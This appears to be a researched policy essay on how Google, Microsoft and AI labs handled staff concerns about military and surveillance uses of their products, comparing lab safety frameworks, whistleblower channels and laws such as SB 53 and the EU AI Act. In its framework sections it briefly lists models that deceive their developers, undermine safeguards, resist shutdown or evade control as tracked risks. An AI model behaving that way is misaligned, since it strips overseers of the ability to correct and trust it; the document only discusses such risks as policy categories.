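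None of these studies compares companies that restrict political talk with companies that don't, and the comparison would be difficult to make with interviews alone. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. The author of one interview study interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and found that they had noticed a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. Researchers could use this method before and after a company changed its rules on political talk, and keep interviewing the employees who left because of the change.

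## Firings over cloud contracts with Israel, 2021 to 2026

Some of the most bitter disputes over military work at Google and Microsoft between 2021 and 2026 concerned Israel. Both companies fired employees who protested, and both complained of politics at work. Microsoft later found evidence for part of its critics' allegations. This makes its case the best available test of whether a company can miss real misuse of its products because the people warning about it sound like activists.

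### Project Nimbus and what staff feared

In April 2021 Israel's finance ministry announced that Google and Amazon had won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing and AI tools to the government, including its defence establishment. The terms reportedly barred the companies from refusing service to any particular government body or withdrawing because of a boycott.

That October, more than 90 Google employees and 300 Amazon employees condemned the contract in an open letter. Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel* quotes their view that it "allows for further surveillance of and unlawful data collection on Palestinians". They also thought it would help Israel expand its settlements. They withheld their names "because we fear retaliation". Later protesters stressed the lack of oversight. If Google had promised to serve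 every agency, it might not be able to stop an abuse even after discovering it.

Google replied that the contract was for ordinary government work in areas such as health, transport and education, not aimed at weapons or intelligence, and that customers had to obey its terms of service. However, in February 2024 the head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate credited the Nimbus cloud with "phenomenal things" in battle. In December 2024, The New York Times reported that months before the company signed the contract, Google's lawyers had worried that its services could be linked to human rights violations, including in the West Bank.

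If that report is right, the lawyers and the protesters had much the same concern. The lawyers could raise it as a legal risk because that was their job. Engineers who raised it didn't have that protection, so whether the concern looked political depended partly on who raised it.

Ariel Koren, a marketing manager and prominent opponent of Nimbus, said Google gave her 17 days in 2022 to agree to move to São Paulo or lose her job. She resigned and called the order retaliation, but the US labor board dismissed her complaint for lack of evidence.

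### The sit-ins and Pichai's memo

In March 2024 Google fired a cloud engineer who had interrupted a company event by shouting that he refused to build technology that "empowers genocide". On 16 April dozens of employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California. Some spent nearly ten hours in the office of Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Police arrested nine people who refused to leave, and the next day Google fired 28 employees.

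*Sundar Pichai tells Google staff he doesn't want any more political debates* (Royle, 2024) quotes a memo from Google's head of security, Chris Rackow, who wrote that the protests had "made co-workers feel threatened" and warned anyone tempted to break the rules to "think again". A spokesperson told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2024), that protesters had physically impeded colleagues' work and kept them out of company facilities. No Tech for Apartheid, the campaign behind the sit-ins, called the firings retaliation.

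Google has a good case against the people who occupied an executive's office, since most employers would discipline staff for a ten-hour occupation whatever it was about. Its case is weaker for some of the 20 or so people it fired over the following days. One software engineer told Mezha (2024) that he had only chatted with the protesters, gone back to work, and later finished his day on a couch near them. He said he worked normally the next day and was fired by email that evening, without anyone from human resources having asked whether he took part. Google insisted that everyone it fired had been directly involved. If the engineer's account is accurate, his colleagues had reason to avoid being seen near a protest for fear of retaliation, whether or not they believed politics had a place at work.

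Sundar Pichai's memo *Building for our AI future* came a day after the 28 firings and was mostly about reorganising Google's AI teams. At the end, he praised the company's "culture of vibrant, open discussion" and then listed what the office was not for. He put debating politics in the same sentence as disrupting coworkers, making them feel unsafe and using the company as "a personal platform".

Rackow had warned staff about their conduct, but Pichai's list also covered a subject, politics, and he gave no example of what he meant. An engineer who would never occupy an office could reasonably wonder whether asking in a meeting how the Israeli government used Google's AI now counted as political debate.

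His reason for restraint was that Google has a duty to be "an objective and trusted provider of information" to users everywhere. That is a sensible reason for a search company not to take sides in a war, but a poor reason for staff not to discuss a contract with one of the parties, because Google had already chosen to work with that party when it signed.

### The DeepMind letter of 2024

In May 2024, about a month after Pichai's memo, some 200 people at Google DeepMind signed the letter against military contracts. The letter said their concern was not "about the geopolitics of any particular conflict".

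The disclaimer probably had more than one purpose. Google had just fired about 50 people after protests about the conflict in Gaza, so the signatories had reason to distance themselves from it. The wording would also have helped them collect signatures, since colleagues who disagreed about Gaza could still agree that DeepMind's models should not go to armies. Some signatories may also have meant it. They appealed to Google's AI principles, which still ruled out weapons, and they may have wanted Google to keep that promise whoever the customer was.

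Only the first of these purposes would be evidence of an apolitical norm. The letter alone does not show how much that purpose mattered, but drafts might. If an early draft had named Nimbus in its main argument and the organisers had cut the mention to protect themselves, the norm would be the likely reason.

Because the letter referred to military customers in general, it gave managers little to investigate. Had the signatories named one customer, they could have asked what that customer stored and which models it used. They also relied on a standard that Google controlled. Once the company dropped its limits on weapons and surveillance work in February 2025, staff could no longer argue that such work broke its own rules.

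### The tribunal claim

Several hundred employees signed a petition to restore the promise. One of them, an AI research engineer at DeepMind in London, lost their job that autumn and brought a claim against Google in a UK employment tribunal. The claim became public in May 2026, but the engineer has stayed anonymous.

Foxglove, a campaign group supporting the engineer's claim, gives the engineer's side in *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026). It says the engineer used internal forums, email and flyers to question Google's support for the Israeli military. In meetings with human resources, the engineer got "the strong impression" that Google discouraged any communication that criticised the change to its principles or linked Google UK to the war. Google dismissed the engineer after more flyers and posters. Foxglove dates the dismissal to October 2025, while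 Computer Weekly dates it to September.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the account "does not accurately reflect the facts", without saying what was wrong with it. The spokesperson also said Google would not dismiss anyone for sharing opinions or for constructive debate in line with company policies. Those policies already restrict political debate, so this assurance is narrower than it sounds.

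According to NDTV, which drew on reporting by The Guardian, the flyers accused Google of providing "military AI" to forces "committing genocide" and asked colleagues, "Is your paycheck worth this?" Some colleagues would have taken that as a personal accusation. Google might argue that it objected to how the engineer campaigned rather than to the concern itself, but it has not said so publicly.

The engineer is claiming unfair dismissal, discrimination on grounds of belief, and punishment for whistleblowing. In the whistleblowing claim, the engineer argues that Google was breaching a legal duty to help prevent genocide and that the flyers and emails were a warning about this. The discrimination claim is based on the engineer's belief that no one should be complicit in war crimes. The same flyers therefore have to count as both a report of wrongdoing and an expression of belief, and a manager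 applying a norm against politics would probably notice only the belief.

If the account of the meetings is accurate, it is unusually direct evidence of an unwritten rule against linking the company to a particular war. But the account comes from one side of a lawsuit, and the phrase "strong impression" suggests that nobody stated the rule outright. DeepMind colleagues who have since sought union recognition share some of the engineer's aims.

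### Protests and filtered emails at Microsoft

Microsoft sells software, cloud storage and AI services to Israel's Ministry of Defense, though it is not part of Nimbus. No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former employees named after Microsoft's cloud service Azure, has protested against these sales since at least May 2024. Later that year Microsoft fired two employees who had organised a vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza, citing breaches of company policy.

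The protests grew in 2025. In April, protesters disrupted Microsoft's 50th anniversary event, and two employees emailed thousands of coworkers asking the company to drop its contracts with the Israeli government. In May, engineer Joe Lopez interrupted a speech by chief executive Satya Nadella and also sent a mass email. Microsoft fired him, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Microsoft is reducing 'politically focused emails' after employees discovered messages mentioning 'Palestine'*.

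That week employees noticed that emails containing "Palestine", "Gaza", "apartheid" or "genocide" were arriving hours late or not at all. The Intercept (2025) saw some of their test messages. "Palestinian" and deliberate misspellings of "Palestine" did not seem to trigger the filter, and emails mentioning Israel arrived without delay.

Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, confirmed to The Intercept that the company was trying to keep "politically focused emails" from people who had not opted in to them. He said employees should not email large numbers of colleagues about "any topic not related to work". In the statement Nolan quotes, a spokesperson complained of "unsolicited email" and did not use the word "political". Microsoft treated a contract with one of its own customers as unrelated to work only in its statement to The Intercept.

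Microsoft's filter selected emails by the words in them and, according to The Intercept, caught every email that mentioned Palestine, however few people it was for. Microsoft had a fair complaint, because tens of thousands of people had received messages they had not asked for, but a company can limit mass email by counting recipients. An engineer warning a manager that a customer might be storing intercepted phone calls from Gaza would have struggled to avoid the filtered words, while a warning about bioweapons would have arrived normally.

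Nobody has shown that the filter stopped such a warning, and the filter may have been in place only briefly. It is still the most concrete example at either company of how a measure against political messages could block a concern about misuse while letting through one about catastrophic risk.

### What Microsoft said it found

On 15 May, a few days before the emails began to disappear, Microsoft (2025) responded to months of questions from employees and the public. It said that an internal review and an outside firm had found "no evidence" that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

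Lopez did not believe it. He wrote in his email that much of the data on Microsoft's cloud was "likely containing data obtained by illegal mass surveillance". He gave no proof, and his use of "likely" suggests he was guessing.

On 6 August The Guardian and two Israeli partners published evidence supporting his guess. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* described how Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls to Azure. The reporters interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Internal Microsoft documents obtained by The Guardian suggested that the company's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though some of it may not have belonged to Unit 8200.

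Three intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several others said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. Microsoft said it had never been aware of any surveillance of civilians through its services. The Israeli military said Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data.

Nine days later Microsoft announced a further review by the law firm Covington & Burling, noting that its standard terms prohibited such use. Protesters set up an encampment at its headquarters and entered the office of its president, Brad Smith, only after this announcement. KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) looks back on the encampment. By late September The New Arab counted a dozen employees fired by Microsoft or arrested over the protests.

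On 25 September, Smith told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators had found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's reporting, including evidence of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. Microsoft's description of this decision differs from some later accounts, including a shareholder proposal from the religious justice group IPJC (2026) and The New Arab's *Microsoft sacks head of Israeli branch over Israeli army's use of Azure*.

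| Account | What Microsoft itself wrote |
|---|---|
| The review determined that the military was using Microsoft products for mass surveillance (The New Arab, 2025) | The review found evidence for "elements" of the reporting, and Microsoft acted to ensure that its services were not used for mass surveillance |
| Microsoft said it would end its work with Unit 8200 (The New Arab, 2026) | It disabled "a set of services" to a unit that Smith did not name |
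| Microsoft confirmed the storage of surveillance data in June 2026 and ended one contract (IPJC) | It announced the evidence in September 2025 and disabled specified subscriptions, without confirming what the ministry had stored |

Microsoft later went further than Smith had, saying in a response published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that some of the ministry's use of storage and AI services had "violated our terms of service". This is hard to reconcile with the May 2025 statement, and Microsoft has not explained how the reviewers missed the violation.

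The cut-off was partial. Smith told staff that Microsoft would keep protecting Israel's cybersecurity, and the company still sells software, cloud and AI services to the ministry. The cut-off also may not have ended the surveillance. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) cites reports that Unit 8200 moved the data out of the country and planned to transfer it to Amazon.

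In May 2026 the digital-rights group EFF joined Amnesty International and others in asking Microsoft to publish its findings. In June the company released a short account of the inquiry, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. The factual findings had not changed, and no investigator had looked at the ministry's files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. No Azure for Apartheid called the investigation a sham (HG, 2026, *No Azure for Apartheid call out Microsoft 'sham' investigation*). The inquiry led Microsoft to cut off a military customer, so "sham" is too strong, but investigators could not establish what the ministry had stored without examining the data.

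### The new reporting channel

In a November 2025 message that GeekWire published, Smith told staff about Trusted Technology Review, a new section of the Integrity Portal, Microsoft's existing site for reporting misconduct. Employees can use the section to report, anonymously if they wish, practices that they believe may violate company policy on how Microsoft develops and deploys its technology. The company's rule against retaliation applies. The portal already accepted legal and ethical concerns, so a determined employee could have used it earlier to report a concern about a customer, but Microsoft had not invited such reports there.

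The channel lets an engineer raise concerns about surveillance without sounding political. Microsoft's terms forbid customers to use its services for mass surveillance of civilians, so the engineer can report a suspected breach without giving an opinion about the war. This works only because Microsoft put the ban in writing and kept it. A Google employee who wanted to report military surveillance in late 2025 could no longer cite Google's AI principles, and the DeepMind engineer's claim relies on international law instead.

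Microsoft's channel for reporting policy violations can do little for employees who think the company should not serve the Israeli military at all, because they want the policy itself to change. In July 2026, eight months after the channel opened, a Microsoft technician in Italy resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200 and told colleagues that they had "the power and the responsibility" to act, according to the Israeli news site ynet (2026). A month later, organisers of the 2025 encampment told KIRO 7 that Microsoft still needed to cut its ties with the Israeli military.

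Microsoft has said it will add the channel to its annual staff training. Publishing the number, subjects and outcomes of the reports it receives would be more useful, because outsiders otherwise cannot judge whether staff trust the channel.

### Whether Microsoft could have found out sooner

Shareholders argue that Microsoft should have found the misuse itself. IPJC stresses that The Guardian identified it when Microsoft's own human rights checks had not. In a filing on Microsoft's investor website, shareholders add that the law firm Foley Hoag advised the company in 2023 to assess its military contracts, and that Microsoft has never publicly confirmed doing so. That advice came from outside lawyers through an official process, so a norm against politics among staff is unlikely to explain any failure to follow it.

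Smith attributed the delay to The Guardian's use of "sources outside Microsoft that had information we could not access". That explanation is incomplete. The reporters also had Microsoft sources and internal Microsoft documents, and Covington found its evidence in the company's financial records, internal documents and messages. Microsoft presumably held much of this material in May, when it announced that it had found nothing.

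Microsoft seems to have lacked a specific allegation in May. It described The Guardian's report as raising "additional and precise allegations". Nobody can tell from a large storage bill what a customer is storing, and a defence ministry has many ordinary reasons to buy storage. Once Microsoft knew to look for phone recordings in the Netherlands, it took seven weeks to find enough evidence to act.

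The protesters probably could not have supplied such an allegation. Most of what they said in public was general, and Lopez's remark about surveillance was a guess. A manager who took that guess seriously in May would naturally have asked which military customers were storing unusual amounts of data, and that might have saved two or three months. But Microsoft did begin the earlier review partly because of its staff's concerns, and it interviewed dozens of employees before announcing that there was no evidence.

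The people most likely to know what the data was were the Microsoft engineers who, according to +972 Magazine, worked with Unit 8200 every day. Some had served in the unit. An intelligence source said that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to be told exactly what the data was, but "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". This is one anonymous person's opinion of what other people knew, and Microsoft denies that it was aware.

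Later events give it some support. In May 2026 Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, had left after Microsoft's global management investigated the subsidiary's work with the ministry. Several managers responsible for governance reportedly left too. According to The Decoder's summary of the Globes report, investigators wanted to know whether the Israeli office had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. In its June summary, Microsoft does not mention the departures but promises to review how it manages security clearances in some countries and to give employees clearer guidance on them. A clearance can bar an employee from telling a manager abroad what a customer is doing.

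If people in Israel knew and kept quiet, their reasons were more likely to be secrecy rules, loyalty to the military or the value of the contract than a reluctance to talk politics. According to +972 Magazine, Microsoft estimated in internal documents from 2023 that the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. A norm against politics would have had more effect on the employees in the United States who objected to the contract but knew little about it.

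A more open debate at headquarters could still have helped by putting the two groups in contact, as the internal post about Project Maven did at Google. A Microsoft employee who had seen the storage figures might have recognised their importance after reading an argument about surveillance in Gaza, and passed them to someone who could investigate. Filtering the word "Gaza" made this less likely. At least one person with access to internal documents did recognise their importance, and a newspaper obtained the documents.

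## How labs and laws separate catastrophic risk from misuse

Microsoft could invite its staff to report surveillance because its terms of service forbid surveillance. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, much of the official safety work concerns other harms, mainly weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that escape human control. Each company lists these harms in its safety framework, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Which harms a company lists can therefore affect which warnings the law protects.

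### What the frameworks track

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tests its models for capabilities that could cause harm on this scale and adds safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

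OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document it wrote to satisfy regulators and published in May 2026, sets a much lower bar. It includes the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, applies to "the most severe potential harms", such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. It doesn't use a number to define these harms. Anthropic leaves other harms to its research on AI's effects on society and to its Usage Policy, which limits what customers may do.

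The misuse section of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers only three kinds of misuse: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A second section covers models that automate AI research or pursue goals their developers did not intend. The current version dates from April 2026 (*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*), when Google DeepMind (2025) also added a new kind of capability level in some areas.

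| Harm | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI that automates AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | No separate threshold | Yes |
| Models that deceive their developers or escape control | Under study, and in the legal framework | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation of people's beliefs | Only in the legal framework | No | Yes |
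| Surveillance by a government customer | No | No | No |

Anthropic's policy mentions governments mainly as attackers who might steal a model or abuse it to cause a catastrophe. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, reviews major contracts, but only for consistency with it. A contract that weakened the safeguards against bioweapons should therefore fail the review, while a contract for mass surveillance could pass.

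The frameworks also give staff information they can use in an argument. Anthropic promises to share unredacted reports on its models' risks with at least 200 employees, and OpenAI lets employees request a summary of test results. Neither framework gives staff similar information about what customers do with a model. For staff who think they need solid data before speaking, this makes concerns about bioweapons even easier to raise than concerns about customers' use of a model.

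### Why surveillance fails OpenAI's criteria

OpenAI fully tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. The danger must be plausible, meaning that OpenAI can trace a path from the model to severe harm. It must be measurable, and the harm must be severe by OpenAI's definition. It must be new, in that nobody could do the same thing at the same scale or cost without advanced AI. The harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

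Help with a bioweapon arguably meets all five criteria. Surveillance fits two of them well, because engineers could test a model's ability to profile people, and being able to do so cheaply would be new. It fits the severity criterion poorly, since being watched does not in itself kill or injure anyone, and few people would agree on the dollar value of lost privacy. A government could also expand surveillance slowly, and its successor could dismantle it. A critic might answer that a government able to identify all its opponents may never have a successor. That is a serious argument, but a lab can't test whether a model would have that effect.

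The criteria also exclude dangers that have nothing to do with party politics. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the list of risks it tracks to a list of research subjects, explaining that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. The research list also includes models that undermine their own safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend.

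### What moved in and out

OpenAI also tracked persuasion as a risk category until April 2025. It dropped the category because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and it thought many of them needed solutions from society as a whole. OpenAI kept its ban on using its products for political campaigning and continued to investigate covert attempts to sway public opinion. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were split over the revision as a whole. Some praised its clearer risk categories, and others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, criticized it.

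Five months later, by contrast, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the company's definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. In May 2026, OpenAI included manipulation in its legal framework, which it designed partly to meet the EU's code of practice for AI developers. OpenAI described its approach as exploratory and expected to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests beforehand.

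OpenAI therefore removed manipulation when it applied its own definition of severe harm and restored it when it applied a regulator's definition. Whether a harm is on these lists depends partly on who writes the definition. OpenAI's legal framework also names election interference as an example of manipulation. Few subjects are more political than elections, so this example is evidence against the idea that labs simply keep political harms out of their frameworks.

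Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy had more effect on how it promised to respond to a danger. According to GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to improve transparency and accountability.

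Anthropic's staff may have less to report under its new safety plans. The company describes the goals in those plans as public goals rather than hard commitments, so missing one may not be a breach.

### Who can report what

OpenAI first published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after criticism of exit agreements that restricted what former staff could say. In January 2026, it replaced that policy with a much longer one (OpenAI, 2026). Employees, interns and contractors may report any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. The policy's examples include misuse, biased outputs and privacy violations. Our engineer could therefore report surveillance to the compliance team, either by name or anonymously.

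OpenAI promises less about what it will do with such a report. If someone makes a credible allegation that a colleague broke a law or company policy, an investigation team leads the response. If someone reports a safety concern, the compliance team and subject experts check whether the right people are deciding the matter with enough information. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation. The reviewers may pass the concern to senior leaders or a board committee, or conclude that it is "a business or policy decision" which those people have already made. An engineer who objected to a signed contract could easily get that answer, since executives had already decided to sign it.

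In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, called the policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company. It judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But the policy offers no appeal, and AIWI doubted that staff could enforce in court any protection against retaliation that the policy promises beyond what the law already requires.

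OpenAI's staff may also go to an outside authority, such as a regulator or Congress, without telling the company first. But when it announced the policy, OpenAI (2026) said its confidentiality agreements still bar current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects. The policy also lists unauthorised leaks to the media as misconduct.

Anthropic's published route is narrower, but the company commits to more. Staff can report a possible breach of the scaling policy, by name or anonymously, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not answer to that officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic commits to investigate promptly, fix confirmed breaches, protect staff who report and update the board every quarter. Anthropic (2026) has since added a way for employees to ask informally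 whether something might be a breach. An engineer worried about a surveillance contract could use this route only if the contract also broke the scaling policy. Otherwise, the engineer would need one of Anthropic's other channels.

Google asks staff to report suspected violations of its code of conduct or any other company policy. They can tell a manager or use a helpline, which Alphabet, its parent company, also opens to temporary staff, vendors, contractors and interns. The helpline accepts anonymous reports, and Google forbids retaliation. Staff can report suspected lawbreaking to a government agency, and misconduct by the most senior executives to a committee of Alphabet's board. A lawful surveillance contract probably doesn't violate Google's code or policies, now that the company has dropped its limits on such work.

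These published rules are incomplete because companies also have internal policies. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, published the companies' answers to a questionnaire about whistleblowing. Anthropic and Google DeepMind said their policies covered all five kinds of concern on the form, OpenAI said its policy covered four, and xAI said its policy covered only breaches of law. One of the five kinds was a credible safety concern that might not involve a breach of any specific policy, which could include surveillance. The form gave loss of control as the example of this kind and did not mention harm by customers, so the answers don't show whether anyone at these companies would accept a report about surveillance.

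### What the law protects

California's law on advanced AI, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
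- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The exclusion matters little for surveillance, which seldom injures 50 people in one incident and would usually fall outside the definition anyway. It could matter more for military uses. If a federal agency lawfully used a model in an attack that killed hundreds of people, the risk would not count as catastrophic.

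SB 53 forbids developers from punishing "covered employees" who report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a cloud engineer working on a government contract might not qualify. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous channel and give the person who used it monthly updates. AIWI noted that OpenAI seems to let all its staff, not just covered employees, use its anonymous channel for such reports.

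Other California law protects employees in general when they report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of law. Employees therefore have the least protection when they report conduct that is harmful but neither illegal nor catastrophic, which could include surveillance under an "all lawful use" contract.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It has no whistleblower section, so staff in New York rely on the state's general labour law. That law protects people who report an employer's practice that they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Unlike California's AI law, it has no 50-casualty threshold, so it may better protect employees who raise some misuse concerns.

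EU law protects more people. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. According to the European appendix to OpenAI's policy, the directive protects current and former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and shareholders. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example after the company and the authorities have failed to act in time. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the EU's code of practice lists informing workers of the whistleblower policy every year as an example of a healthy risk culture.

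European staff can also report some kinds of surveillance as breaches of the AI Act. The Act bans certain practices, including building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet, and restricts live facial recognition by police in public places. It exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so an engineer could probably report a police force for breaking these rules but not an intelligence agency for doing the same thing.

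In the United States, the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect reports of federal law violations or of a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security. AIWI noted in January 2026 that Congress had not passed it. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. It would require companies to publish safety information, much as SB 53 does, and undergo regular audits, but for three years it would block state laws on the development of AI models. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that House Democrats intended to oppose it and that Republican leaders were sceptical. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December.

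Transformer also mentioned a bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin that would bar the Defense Department from using AI to spy on Americans. It could help the engineer more than either of the other bills, even though it is not a whistleblower bill. If such surveillance became illegal, someone who objected to it would be reporting a breach of law instead of disagreeing with a contract, so most existing channels and protections would apply.

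### Four concerns under the same rules

The table applies these rules to four concerns, assuming that nobody has broken any other law and that the company has no further policy on the subject.

| Concern | Safety frameworks | Reporting channels | SB 53 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives useful help with a bioweapon | All three cover it | All three companies accept a report if the company ignored its framework; OpenAI also accepts less definite worries | Protected if the risk is catastrophic and the employee is covered | A listed risk |
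| A model evades oversight | Anthropic and Google DeepMind cover it; OpenAI mainly studies it | The same as for bioweapons | The same as for bioweapons | A listed risk |
| A government customer conducts mass surveillance | None covers it | OpenAI accepts a report without promising an investigation; Anthropic's scaling-policy route and Google's helpline probably do not fit | Outside the definition | Bans some practices, but exempts national security |
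| A user seems to be planning violence | None covers an attack on this scale | The same as for surveillance | Outside the definition in nearly all cases | Probably not a listed risk |

Surveillance and a violent user get almost the same treatment, although only surveillance is politically divisive. The frameworks leave out a user planning a mass shooting because one attacker with a gun kills too few people and may need no special help from a model. If a norm against politics had set these boundaries, we would expect the frameworks to cover the violent user along with bioweapons.

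### The Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI had already faced a case of this kind. In June 2025 its automated systems flagged an account whose user had described scenes of gun violence, and the company banned the account. According to The Wall Street Journal, about a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some wanted to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI decided not to because it judged that the case did not meet its standard for contacting the police, which was a credible and imminent plan to cause serious physical harm. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack.

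The employees recognised the danger, spoke up and reached people with the authority to act. The company then set the concern aside, though nobody seems to have objected that it was political. The case is good evidence that a company can set aside a misuse concern even when an apolitical norm plays no part. It does not show that the norm is harmless elsewhere, since many employees could already have decided not to mention a surveillance concern by the time the company judged it against the same kind of threshold.

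OpenAI said it set a high standard for reporting users to the police because it had to weigh the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress an unnecessary police visit can cause. ChatGPT has more than a billion users a month, so if OpenAI wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of them, it would send the police 10,000 innocent people's names every month. An employee worried about surveillance might object to that as strongly as a colleague objects to staying silent about a threat. After the attack, OpenAI loosened its standard and told the Canadian government it would report the same account under the new one.

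OpenAI's revised policy on raising concerns might not have changed the outcome. An employee who disagreed with the decision could have taken it to the compliance team, which would have asked whether the right people had made it with enough information. If so, the team could have closed the matter, even though the decision turned out to be wrong.

### The case for narrow categories

An outside auditor can check whether a lab ran its bioweapons tests and added safeguards when a model crossed the threshold, but would find it much harder to check a promise to avoid "harm to society". According to Transformer, Illinois has passed a bill that requires audits of whether companies follow their own frameworks, and such audits depend on specific commitments.

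Clear definitions also help employees. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework for basing its whistleblower provisions on the term "severe risk" without defining it. An engineer could not tell in advance whether such a law would protect them if they reported a concern. Someone with a mortgage or a work visa might reasonably stay quiet, so the broad wording could protect fewer people than a narrow, clear definition would.

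Narrow categories may also attract wider support. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who compete and disagree about much else, signed a joint letter in 2026 asking Congress to require checks on orders of synthetic DNA, which could help someone make a bioweapon. They probably would not have signed one about military surveillance that year. Legislators might have rejected SB 53 if it had also restricted police and immigration agencies, though this is a guess. Supporters of a narrow law can fairly say that it protects some warnings now.

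OpenAI also argues that setting a high bar gives the worst risks attention in proportion to their size. A safety committee that had to consider every offensive answer and doubtful customer might have less time for a model that could help start a pandemic.

### The case against them

The narrow categories are harder to measure than their supporters suggest. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that experts have no agreed way to evaluate loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and again in July 2026, and admitted that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". If labs can accept this much uncertainty about automated research, uncertainty about surveillance is a weak reason to exclude it.

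Thresholds based on a single incident also miss harm that builds up. Suppose a model helps a government wrongly detain ten people a day. After a year it would have contributed to 3,650 wrongful detentions, without any one incident coming close to 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. A company could comply fully with its framework and with SB 53 throughout.

The categories also leave out much of what experts fear. Transformer described a study in which 272 experts from 37 countries identified the most likely causes of harm from AI, and the top five included misinformation and the centralisation of power. Google DeepMind's manipulation category could cover some of the misinformation, but a customer's use of AI to concentrate power would not by itself cross a threshold in any of the three frameworks.

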